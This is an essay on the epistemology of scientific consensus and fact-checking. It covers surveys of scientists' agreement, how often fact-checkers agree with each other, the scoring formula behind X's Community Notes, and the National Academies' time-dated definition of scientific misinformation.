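One reply is that step 3 doesn't follow from a list of failures, however long. Suppose scientists in the past proposed 1,000 theories, of which 100 were true, and that 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones were successful. That gives 95 successful true theories and 90 successful false ones. A historian could list 90 successful theories that were false, even though success raised a theory's chance of being true from 10% to 51%. If half of today's theories are true and the same rates apply, a successful one has a 90% chance of being true. These rates are invented,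 and nobody knows the real ones, but the argument needs some estimate of them, which a list of failures doesn't provide.

Other philosophers reply that only some kinds of success count, such as predicting something new and surprising. Laudan's list still contains difficult cases. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a round object's shadow, which nobody expected, and an experiment in 1818 or soon after found one. Fresnel thought that the waves travelled through an ether. Defenders say that the prediction came from his equations, which physicists kept. Critics answer that it is easy to pick out the right parts of a theory once we know which parts survived.

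Scientists can also agree to use a theory without agreeing that it is true. Miller notes that some eighteenth-century scientists thought caloric was real, while others treated it as a convenient way of calculating. If he is right, the caloric theory is a weaker example of a mistaken consensus than it appears, because many of the scientists who used it never agreed that caloric existed.

### Alternatives nobody thought of

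In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. This is safe only if they have thought of the true theory, and he argues that in the past they often had not. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that all parts of the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and so pass traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, though the evidence of the time fitted that idea too. If Darwin and others repeatedly missed serious alternatives, today's scientists have probably missed some as well.

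Critics reply that there are now far more scientists to think of alternatives. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. Diversity should help, since people with different assumptions tend to think of different hypotheses. Miller uses this point to defend his own condition.

Stanford's argument applies most strongly to theories about things nobody can observe, where scientists have to reason by elimination. It applies much less to the claim that human cells have 46 chromosomes, because biologists can spread the chromosomes out and count them instead of ruling out other numbers. A scientific consensus usually covers claims of both kinds, so doubts about theories of unobservable things don't automatically extend to everything else scientists agree on.

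### Vickers on science that is here to stay

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, thinks we can identify many scientific claims that will last as long as science does. His examples on OUPblog (2022) include that the Sun is a star, that the continents drift, and that the school textbook account of human respiration is right. In an interview in The Philosopher, he says that nearly all philosophers of science, including those who doubt that theories are true, accept that there are some established facts.

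Most philosophers have tried to identify future-proof scientific claims by looking at the scientific evidence, which Vickers thinks is a mistake. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* explains his argument that the evidence for a major claim is too vast and specialised for any one scientist to master, and that someone who managed it would still see it from one possibly biased perspective. Successful predictions aren't enough either. In the early nineteenth century, Johann Meckel correctly predicted that mammal embryos would have structures like gill slits, but his theory that embryos pass through the adult forms of lower animals was wrong.

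Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, judges whether a claim is "future-proof" by looking only at the scientists. In his view, a claim qualifies if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would describe the claim as a scientific fact. He says no claim meeting this criterion has ever been overturned.

Requiring the community to be international has a good historical basis. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift as hopeless, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A survey of American geologists would have found far more agreement than a worldwide one.

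The claim that the criterion has never failed is harder to assess, because nobody asked past scientists the question. We don't know, for example, whether 95% of biologists surveyed in 1950 would have called it a fact that humans have 48 chromosomes. A defender of Vickers could say that too few people worked on human chromosomes, or that many of those who did had private doubts. Either answer may be right, but both are easier to give now that we know the number was wrong. The ulcer case is similar. The criterion probably does pick out very reliable claims, but guesses about how past scientists would have answered are weak evidence that it has never failed.

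### Asking 20,000 scientists

Vickers has since tried to measure agreement directly. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (Vickers, Adamo et al., 2024) reports a survey emailed in June 2023 to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Where possible, each email came from someone at the scientist's own institution. It linked to a single statement, that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19, and offered five responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An earlier trial had shown how much the choice of statement mattered, because, according to Coda Story, a question about the colour of grass led to a philosophical argument and almost worthless data.

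Of those invited, 6,807 (33.9%) responded, which is high for this kind of survey. A leading survey of climate scientists had a response rate of 25%, and one on the origin of Covid-19 had 14.8%, with 168 participants. Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed with the statement. Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else, at 93.5%.

One of the best-supported claims in recent medicine falls short of Vickers's 95%, but this doesn't make it doubtful. Some scientists say that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease but that many things cause it, including people's lifestyles. Vickers and colleagues also suspect that some people chose "strongly disagree" because it came first on the list, or answered carelessly.

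The survey in Argentina shows how much wording matters. At first, only 78% of scientists at the country's main public research institution agreed that it was "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19. Six months later, Vickers and colleagues emailed 577 of them a Spanish statement that "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes Covid-19. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. The scientists had probably not changed their minds about the virus. "Beyond reasonable doubt" reads awkwardly in Argentina, and the first invitation came from a philosopher, so some may have thought the question was about the limits of knowledge.

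Nonresponse is another problem. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 respondents but 93.2% among all respondents, so it must have been only about 89% among the 2,302 who responded later. If the scientists who never responded were like the late responders, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%. They might instead have been too busy to answer a question they found obvious.

The level of agreement also depends on how neutral answers are counted. Suppose that of 100 scientists 90 agree, 6 are neutral and 4 disagree. Agreement is 90%, or 96% if the neutral answers are left out, so the claim passes a 95% threshold only if they are. Vickers and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on different claims by the same method and comparing the results, instead of relying on a threshold. If agreement that a virus causes Covid-19 is 93%, then a similar result for a similarly worded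 statement about climate change would indicate a solid consensus.

Levels of agreement can be compared only if the survey statements have similar wording. In February 2024 the same method found that 86.5% of astrobiologists agreed that extraterrestrial life is likely to exist. That is less than seven points below the figure for Covid-19, even though there is no direct evidence of such life, because it is much easier to agree that something is "likely" than that it is "beyond reasonable doubt".

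Large surveys can also put lists of dissenters in proportion. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has collected the names of more than 1,000 scientists who doubt it, including mathematicians and engineers. If we define "scientist" that broadly, there are at least 10 million in the world, and 1,000 is 0.01% of them. The list therefore doesn't show that the consensus is weak, though showing that it is strong takes a representative sample.

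Vickers and colleagues have been building a network to poll scientists' opinions regularly. It grew to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, though Linköping University reported in January 2025 that they were still looking for permanent funding. According to C-SCOPE's *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation*, more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the 2024–27 phase.

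### Shared bias

Counting scientists more carefully doesn't rule out that they all share the same bias. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad write in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (2024) that consensus among scientists or fact-checkers "may represent shared biases as much as it represents objective truth". They add that researchers use subjective judgment to decide what counts as a consensus, and that consensuses change. They worry that misinformation researchers end up studying belief in ideas the researchers personally dislike.

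They are right that a consensus is not the same as the truth, and the surveys support their point about judgment. But the possibility of shared bias doesn't tell us how likely it is in a particular case. Bias explains an agreement only if the members share it and it would have led them to the claim even if the claim were false. It is hard to think of a bias that would make physicists, chemists and doctors in twelve countries wrongly believe that a virus causes Covid-19. It is much easier to think of one when researchers with similar politics agree that their opponents are more gullible, which is close to the case that concerns Uscinski and colleagues.

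Nash cites psychiatrists' former agreement that homosexuality was a mental illness as an example of a consensus that deserved public criticism. Whether something counts as an illness depends partly on values, and the psychiatrists shared the values of their society. Interviewing more psychiatrists from the same society would not have exposed the problem, but activists from outside the profession helped expose it.

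Uscinski and colleagues suggest that instead of calling a claim false, researchers could say it "defies a scientific consensus" and define that consensus. This is good advice if the researchers have checked only the consensus. But Uscinski and colleagues go too far when they warn that the burden of proving a claim false may be impossible to meet, because that is true only if proof requires certainty. A fallibilist, who accepts that any belief could be mistaken, can still say that the claim that human cells normally have 48 chromosomes is false.

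### Whose agreement, and for whom

Agreement among experts matters most to people who can't assess the evidence themselves. A parent deciding about a vaccine can't read every trial, so the agreement of researchers in many countries, using different methods, is usually better evidence for that parent than any single study. A specialist who has read the trials should give the agreement less additional weight, since colleagues agreed largely because of the same trials, but it is still a useful check on whether the specialist has misread them.

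Researchers also have a reason to test claims they would advise others to accept. In 1984, a patient with an ulcer had little choice but to trust the consensus that stomach acid was the cause. Barry Marshall knew of bacteria in patients' stomachs, so he had good reason to keep investigating. If every doctor had deferred to the consensus as the patient did, nobody would have found the mistake.

A consensus supports only the claim its members agree on. Radiologists' agreement about how many deaths early mammograms prevent is evidence about the number. Their agreement that every woman should start mammograms at 40 would be much weaker evidence that she should, because the right choice also depends on her values. A fact-checker who relies on a consensus needs to say who agrees, on what exactly, and since when.

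People also have to know that a consensus exists before they can use it as evidence. NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) describes a US survey from April 2026 in which 58% of respondents knew that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 20% thought that scientists disagreed a lot.

Someone who distrusts scientists won't be persuaded by the percentage of them who agree, since they suspect the whole group would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. Agreement from people who had a reason to disagree is better evidence for such a person. According to Weatherall, the tobacco companies' own scientists were getting the same results on smoking and cancer in the 1960s as everyone else. If smoking had been harmless, they would have been the researchers most likely to say so.

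## Agreement among fact-checkers and among readers

Journalists, rather than surveys of scientists, check some of the claims made in election speeches, and researchers and platforms often treat the journalists' verdicts as a stand-in for the truth. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026). Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether fact-checkers' verdicts deserve this trust.

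### Can a speech be rated?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and that they rate predictions. Suppose a senator says that a new tax eliminated 50,000 jobs last year and will eliminate twice as many next year. The senator is claiming that the jobs disappeared, that the tax was the cause, and that next year's losses will be twice as large. Readers can't tell from a rating of "half true" which claims are true, and nobody can check the forecast yet. Uscinski and Butler traced both habits to an assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. On that assumption, a politician who contradicts the facts as the fact-checker sees them must be lying, at least to some degree.

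Fact-checkers can correct the two habits without giving up fact-checking. According to *Show Me the Work* (2025), which draws on interviews with fact-checkers, organisations such as Full Fact and Pagella Politica publish a verdict of a sentence or more instead of a label, so they can say which parts of a claim are true. The criticism about interpretation is harder to answer. Several of the fact-checkers had trouble explaining how they reached their verdicts, and one spoke of "instinct", though when pressed they pointed to the evidence.

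AEI's *When Fact Checkers Stop Checking Facts* (2025), an opinion piece from an American think tank, makes a recent version of the complaint. It objects to headlines saying there is "no evidence" for a claim, since nobody can search all the information in existence. This objection is weak, because most readers will take the phrase to mean that the speaker offered no evidence and the journalist found none. A stronger example in the piece is Donald Trump's claim to have stopped six wars, which PolitiFact rated "mostly false". Nobody can observe what would have happened without him, but a journalist can check whether each war was under way and whether it has ended.

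Michelle Amazeen's *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) was the main reply to Uscinski and Butler. She objected that they had drawn examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly and had not quantified some of their criticisms. She also reported a study in which fact-checkers agreed with each other to a high degree. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared politics could explain such agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that she had overlooked the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

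Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right. As with scientists, its value as evidence depends on how likely the fact-checkers would have been to agree if they were wrong. Politics seems unlikely to lead two newsrooms to the same mistake about whether Congress raised its own pay, since the pay rates are public. It could much more easily lead them to the same mistake about what the national debt will do to the economy. So Uscinski's objection is strongest for claims that need the most interpretation.

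### Counting agreements

Studies have found that fact-checkers agree on anywhere from about two thirds of claims to nearly all of them. At the high end, the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, the same two that Amazeen studied. FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on all but about three.

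A high rate of agreement can overstate how consistently fact-checkers judge claims. If they find fault with 95% of the claims they choose, two fact-checkers assigning verdicts at random in that proportion would still agree about 90% of the time.

Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, compared how the same three organisations had handled three disputes: whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has, and what the national debt will lead to. They found that the organisations differed substantially in both the questions they asked and the answers they gave. The three agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

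Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that PolitiFact and the *Post* overlapped on only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on middle ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false". A 2017 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, quotes an earlier version of the paper that reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, far below the 0.86 that Sharevski's two coders reached.

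Lim's result also counts against the idea that a shared political bias produces most of the agreement between fact-checkers. If it did, they should agree especially well where the evidence leaves the most room for opinion, but they agreed least on those ratings. This doesn't show that either organisation was unbiased.

*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for Lim's study and for a study of the 2022 presidential election in Brazil. The table compares these counts with those for the campaign advertisements and for a larger study, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023).

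| Fact-checkers | Material | Overlapping checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck.org, PolitiFact, *Washington Post* | Campaign advertisements, 2008 and 2012 | 150 | About 98% |
| PolitiFact, *Washington Post* | Politicians' statements, 2013–2016 | 77 | 64% |
| Five Brazilian organisations | Election of 2022 | 142 | 68% |
| Snopes, PolitiFact | All topics, 2016–2022 | 749 | 70% |

Lee and colleagues used software to find claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked, then compared the ratings. When they merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", agreement rose from 70% to 74%. Merging grades can only raise agreement, because it creates no new disagreements. The team then read the 228 cases in which the original ratings differed and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

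| Why the ratings differed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | PolitiFact has no rating for "satire" or "miscaptioned" |
| Different focus | 59 | Congress raised its pay by 21%: "false" at Snopes, but "mostly false" at PolitiFact because office budgets had risen |
| Different claims | 57 | "Five people died" during the Capitol riot, and "only one person died on that day" |
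| Different dates | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack: "unproven", then "false" at PolitiFact three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | Whether Ben Carson meant only immigrants when he said "anyone" who commits voter fraud should lose their citizenship |

On this reading, the two organisations contradicted each other in one of 749 cases. That count is fair if "contradiction" means that one called a claim roughly true and the other called it roughly false. Someone who wants to know how wrong a claim is would find more disagreement, since "false" and "mostly false" are different answers to that question. The 57 pairs of different claims shouldn't be counted. Without them, the ratings were identical in 521 of 692 cases, or 75%.

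In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) looked at 513 statements that Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated between "half true" and "pants on fire", its worst rating. The *Washington Post*'s list of his false and misleading claims included 77% of these statements. For 109 statements that both had rated for severity, the ratings had a moderate correlation of .45. The *Post* gave its worst rating, four Pinocchios, to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

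Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false. Their data support this less firmly than it sounds, because the *Post*'s list contains only claims that it judged false or misleading. The *Post* might have checked and accepted a statement missing from the list, or never checked it. The better evidence is that only one of the 64 statements PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true was on the *Post*'s list. In a sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had also covered eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about what was true.

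All these studies cover only claims that at least two organisations checked. Software matched only 2,977 (2.6%) of the 113,762 claims that Altuncu and colleagues collected from 39 organisations to a claim checked by another organisation. Claims that attract several fact-checkers are probably more prominent, and may be easier to settle. The agreement rates are therefore weak evidence about the other 97%.

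People who see the same evidence also don't always draw the same conclusion. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) reports that five medical experts judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts, and that their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. Five claims are too few to generalise from, but the result fits Lim's, because medical claims are often of the "it depends" kind.

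It seems reasonable to trust fact-checkers when they call something plainly false and to give their finer grades less weight. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's website, similarly described assigning a rating as an editorial method rather than a scientific one.

Some tests of language models, the software behind chatbots, use fact-checkers' verdicts as an answer key. A 2023 test by Google researchers measures how far a model agrees with trusted publishers, which they call "trusted source alignment". *TSVer* (2025) takes 304 claims from 41 fact-checking sites. Because fact-checkers mostly pick dubious claims, its key marks 54% as refuted, so a model that rejected every claim would score 54%. For *NewsBench* (2026), experts judged the claims. They agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so senior experts settled the key. A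 senior fact-checker also reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

### Setting truth aside

Uscinski and colleagues extended the criticism of fact-checkers to the researchers who rely on them. They argue that truth is not self-evident, and that a researcher who looks up a verdict has still had to decide which fact-checker to believe. In their view, misinformation research therefore has no dependable method for telling true from false, so they distrust its findings about who believes falsehoods. They suggest that researchers study beliefs while leaving open whether they are true, as opinion researchers have done in the past.

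One of their arguments is that if a claim were "unambiguously false", nobody would believe it. But a claim can be false without being obviously false. Many biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and the photographs that refuted them leave little doubt.

Misinformation researchers such as Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reply that many falsehoods can be identified. Their main example is the claim that Joe Biden stole the 2020 US election. Sixty-two courts dismissed or ruled against lawsuits questioning the result, and judges work differently from fact-checkers and psychologists. The evidence is sometimes even better when the deception was deliberate. Tobacco companies' internal documents show that they knew smoking was linked to lung cancer while they disputed it in public. Lewandowsky and his co-authors accept that other disputes have no single right answer. When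 Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, Americans could reasonably disagree about whether it was fairer to vaccinate old people first, which would have saved more lives, or essential workers, who included more people from ethnic minorities.

These examples show that researchers can establish that some claims are false. They don't remove the worry about conclusions drawn from a list of false claims, because someone has to choose the list. Suppose that people believe 40% of the false claims that flatter their own party and 10% of those that flatter the other. A researcher tests them on 20 false claims:

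| Claims on the list | Average believed by right-wing participants | Average believed by left-wing participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flatter the right, 10 flatter the left | 5 | 5 |
| 15 flatter the right, 5 flatter the left | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Every claim on both lists is false and the two groups are equally gullible, yet the second list makes right-wing participants look almost twice as gullible. If more falsehoods circulate on one side, the uneven list may still be the right one for measuring how many false beliefs each group holds. Uscinski and colleagues are therefore right to warn against generalising from a small number of claims, even when every claim has been judged correctly.

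Some research can leave open what is true. A psychologist can ask why people believe that the election was stolen without saying whether it was. But a researcher who tests whether a warning label makes people's beliefs more accurate has to know which beliefs are accurate.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects*, propose measuring disagreement rather than misinformation. They think that software can detect disagreement without anyone having to judge who is right, and that harms such as polarisation and vaccine refusal depend on conflicts over values and identity as well as on false beliefs. In letters to *The New York Times* from 1950 to 2022, they found that disagreement had been rising since 2006, though the letters also reflect what the editors choose to print.

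Hodel and West say that they aren't relativists and that the evidence often clearly supports one side. Their method, however, misses falsehoods that everybody accepts. They hold that the harms people blame on misinformation require disagreement but not misinformation. That may be true of polarisation, but a shared falsehood can also harm people. Patients with ulcers took antacids for years because doctors agreed on the wrong cause, and a measure of disagreement would not have detected the error.

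van der Sluis (2025), in *From Validity to Inter-Subjectivity*, would have search engines report reliability, by which he means how well a claim agrees with other claims, and stop trying to judge validity, meaning whether evidence justifies it. A search result might show how many sources support it, whether anyone has challenged it and whether it gives only one side. He argues that such signals make sense only if people expect others to share their standards, and found some evidence that they do. In an experiment with invented disagreements, participants were more likely to say that one party was right when the dispute was about accuracy or completeness, or when the source was an expert.

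These signals would help a reader who has no time to investigate. But a count of supporting sources is useful only to the extent that the sources are independent. In 1950, it would have shown about 40 studies supporting the mistaken figure of 48 human chromosomes. Van der Sluis also wants to expose attempts to present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. That requires someone to judge which view the evidence supports, which he hoped to avoid.

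### Ratings from people who usually disagree

One way to test whether fact-checkers share a bias is to compare their ratings with those of a politically mixed group. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans read only headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small, politically balanced crowd matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other. This is better evidence against Uscinski's explanation than agreement among newsrooms, because the crowd's politics were mixed. Individual members of such crowds can be erratic, but averaging their ratings cancels out some of their errors. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports low agreement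 among crowd workers judging politicians' statements, and that the same statement could get a different verdict on a different rating scale.

X, formerly Twitter, uses a related idea in Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. Until March 2022 a majority decided whether a note was helpful, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Since then, a note has appeared under a post only if people with different points of view rate it helpful. According to *Community Notes* (2025), Meta modelled its own programme on X's.

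The core of X's system is a formula that predicts how a given person will rate a given note, on a scale where "helpful" is 1, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "not helpful" is 0:

predicted rating = *a* + *g* + *h* + *r* × *n*

Here *a* is a baseline for all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater tends to be, and *h* is how helpful the note is apart from anyone's viewpoint. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, *r* and *n*, are positions on a line with 0 in the middle. For example, let *a* be 0.3, *g* 0.1, *h* 0.4 and *n* 0.3. A rater at 0.6, on the same side as the note, should give it 0.98, and an equally generous rater at −0.6 should give it 0.62.

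The software searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings. It places people close together if they rate notes alike, without any data on who is left-wing. When one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the approval and *h* stays low. A note must have an *h* of at least 0.40 and an *n* between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet some further conditions.

The software also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the effect is the same as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero. Take what remains of each rating after subtracting the baseline, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term. If the average remainder over *k* ratings is *m*, then

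*h* = *m* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

A note with an average remainder of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach a score of 0.40, and one with an average of 0.45 needs 72. This protects against small groups of friends voting for each other's notes, but it also means that a favourable rating can lower a note's score. Suppose the first note has its 18 ratings and a score just above 0.40. If a nineteenth person rates it mildly helpful, with a remainder of 0.3, the score falls to 0.397, which is below the 0.40 threshold.

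### What the notes measure

The score measures whether people who usually disagree find a note helpful, not whether the note is true. If the system had existed in 1950, a note that wrongly gave the number of chromosomes in a human cell as 48 would have passed easily. A true note can also fail because one side dislikes it. Still, agreement across a political divide is better evidence of truth than agreement within a party, since people who approve a note that embarrasses their own side probably have some reason other than loyalty.

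Whether readers count as agreeing depends on which divide the system recognises. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) reran the basic Community Notes model on 212.9 million ratings, placing each person on two scales instead of one. One scale matched left and right. They interpret the other, which was largely independent of politics, as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

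X's single scale can't distinguish a note that interests nobody from one that people who trust institutions find helpful and others reject. Some of the unpublished notes may just have been worse, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge. They leave open whether X should publish notes that divide raters by their trust in institutions. If the aim is to show only what both sides of any major divide accept, X is right to withhold them. But then corrections that rest on the word of a health agency will tend to go unpublished, however accurate, because raters disagree about whether to trust the agency.

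The notes that do appear seem accurate, at least on some topics. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate. There is less evidence about political claims, where accuracy is harder to establish. Laprevotte also cites findings that a published note reduces resharing of a misleading post by 45% to 62%.

X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most misleading posts are already past their peak. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes raters find helpful enough to publish had been broadly falling since May 2024. Laprevotte reports a publication rate of 6% from Meta. AEI describes a *Washington Post* columnist who submitted 65 notes to Meta's programme and saw three published. AEI correctly objects that this doesn't measure how much misinformation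 there was before and after Meta dropped its fact-checkers.

A shortage of ratings explains part of this. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes on X that met every condition except the score. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Language affects publication for the same reason. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the gap disappeared when they held the number of ratings per note constant.

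Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger in every respect than those of several notes that X has already published. When he replayed 857,256 notes under this rule, it published 35,945 more notes, and raters sampled to represent the population found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. The test again measured whether people find notes helpful, not whether the notes are accurate, so it shows only that X could publish more notes of the same kind.

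The absence of a note may also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate. A reader who sees a post without a note can't tell whether nobody objected to it, the raters disagreed, or a good note has not yet received its eighteenth rating.

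## Standards tied to a date

People who check posts or rate notes have to use the evidence they have on the day, and later evidence may contradict their verdicts. One way to allow for this is to judge whether a claim agreed with the evidence when somebody made it, so that a later discovery doesn't make the verdict wrong. The National Academies committee on misinformation about science developed a standard of this kind in its December 2024 report, which defines misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time".

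### Weight, acceptance and time

"Weight" covers both the quality and the quantity of the evidence. The National Academies committee gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, where one well-designed randomised trial can outweigh a larger number of observational studies, which only record what happens to people who did or didn't take the treatment. But the committee doesn't put randomised trials first for every question. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is overwhelming, even though nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years. Weighing evidence therefore takes some expertise in the subject, as the committee acknowledges, and two experts may weigh the same studies differently, as Kopans and Gøtzsche did with the mammography trials.

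The meaning of "accepted" is less clear. The committee says that scientists usually establish a consensus through peer-reviewed articles, the guidelines of expert bodies and the decisions of funding agencies. It admits that consensus partly reflects power. Established scientists have more resources and bigger platforms than dissenters, and they may dismiss a challenge because of their shared values. A dissenter who can't answer on equal terms may then face accusations of spreading misinformation. The committee adds that expert bodies and funding agencies can themselves promote errors, such as the belief that some races are genetically superior.

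In its concluding chapter, the National Academies committee includes the eugenics research of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries among its historical cases of misinformation, and notes that prominent scientific institutions spread it. This is a problem for the definition, because if "accepted" means whatever the leading scientists of the day accepted, much of that research agreed with the accepted evidence and was not misinformation when it appeared. The committee can keep the example only if evidence has to deserve acceptance, by standards that scientists of the time could have applied. They could have asked, for example, whether poverty explained the differences they attributed to heredity. This seems the better reading, but it makes the standard harder to use. A whole generation of experts can be wrong about the weight of its own evidence, so a researcher can't find out how the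 evidence stood just by asking them.

"At the time" refers to when somebody makes the claim. The date matters most for new subjects. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers didn't know whether the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine helped patients, and within months several studies indicated that it did not. A doctor's claim in March 2020 that it might work was consistent with the evidence, but the same claim in 2022 was not. Evidence on older subjects, such as the harm done by lead in drinking water, changes much more slowly.

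When there is little evidence either way, people often rely on a presumption. The committee mentions that new drugs are presumed not to work, and to be possibly risky, until somebody shows otherwise. This is a sensible rule for approving drugs, but it doesn't turn a lack of evidence into evidence against a drug. The claim that an untested drug works is unsupported, but it isn't yet inconsistent with the evidence, so the definition, taken literally, doesn't cover it.

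The committee describes two more places where the boundary is blurred. One is where people's values differ. Britain's National Health Service recommends electronic cigarettes to people who want to stop smoking, while American scientists are still arguing over the pros and cons. Someone whose goals differ from the health service's might call its advice inaccurate, even if they agree on what the studies found.

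Simplification is the other. Doctors call anticoagulants "blood thinners", though the drugs slow clotting and don't thin the blood. Patients still get a roughly correct idea of what the drugs are for. But the definition as written covers the phrase, because it applies to what people assert as well as what they imply. The committee says that social norms help decide which simplifications go too far. That is probably true, but it means that two judges with the same evidence can reach different verdicts.

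The committee also applies its standard to the word "false", defining false science information as a mischaracterisation of the weight of evidence at a particular moment. Its example is that "vaccines cause autism" was false in 2024 because a large body of research was decisively against it. That research is an excellent reason to think the claim false. But if "false" meant "contrary to the evidence of the moment", then "human cells have 46 chromosomes" would have been false in 1950 and true in 1960. The committee's definition of misinformation works without this definition of "false".

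### Four kinds of claim

A claim can be true or false, and the evidence available when someone makes it can support or contradict it. The table gives an example of each combination. It compares the committee's standard, which is tied to a date, with the older definition, which requires misinformation to be false.

| What someone said | True? | Evidence at the time | Misinformation, if that means false information? | Misinformation by the dated standard? | By the dated standard, if someone said it today? |
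|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human cells have 46 chromosomes" (1960) | Yes | For | No | No | No |
| "Human cells have 46 chromosomes" (1950) | Yes | Against | No | Yes | No |
| "Human cells have 48 chromosomes" (1950) | No | For | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Drinking bleach cures Covid-19" (2020) | No | Against | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking whether a claim from 1950 is misinformation now could mean judging what a biologist said in 1950 or judging someone who repeats it today. The first judgment never changes, because it depends on the evidence of 1950, which is fixed. Someone who repeats the claim today is judged by today's evidence. When the committee says that the claims it counts as misinformation can change over time, it can only mean the second kind of judgment.

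If misinformation is false information, every biologist who taught students in 1950 that humans have 48 chromosomes was spreading it, though they needn't have been to blame. Under the dated standard, these teachers were not spreading misinformation, but a colleague who said 46 would have been.

How often this happens depends on how reliable the accepted evidence is. Suppose it supports the right answer on 95 of 100 questions, and a contrarian denies the accepted answer to all 100. Every denial is inconsistent with the evidence, but five are true. A reader who sees all 100 labeled "misinformation" cannot tell which five are true. In a new field there might be many more than five.

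### Being right too early

Someone who announced in 1960 that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers would have been right, although a 1954 study had apparently ruled bacteria out. By the committee's definition, they would also have been spreading misinformation about science. The committee says scientists should keep exploring hypotheses that could overturn the accepted view, and that a claim at odds with today's evidence may later become "a reasonable alternative view". But its definition makes no exception for people who explore such hypotheses.

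A defender of the definition can point out that the dissenter could have made a more cautious claim, such as "The 1954 study may have missed the bacteria, and somebody should look again." That claim was consistent with the evidence of 1960. Someone who said, without any new support, that bacteria *do* cause ulcers was overconfident, even though the claim turned out to be right.

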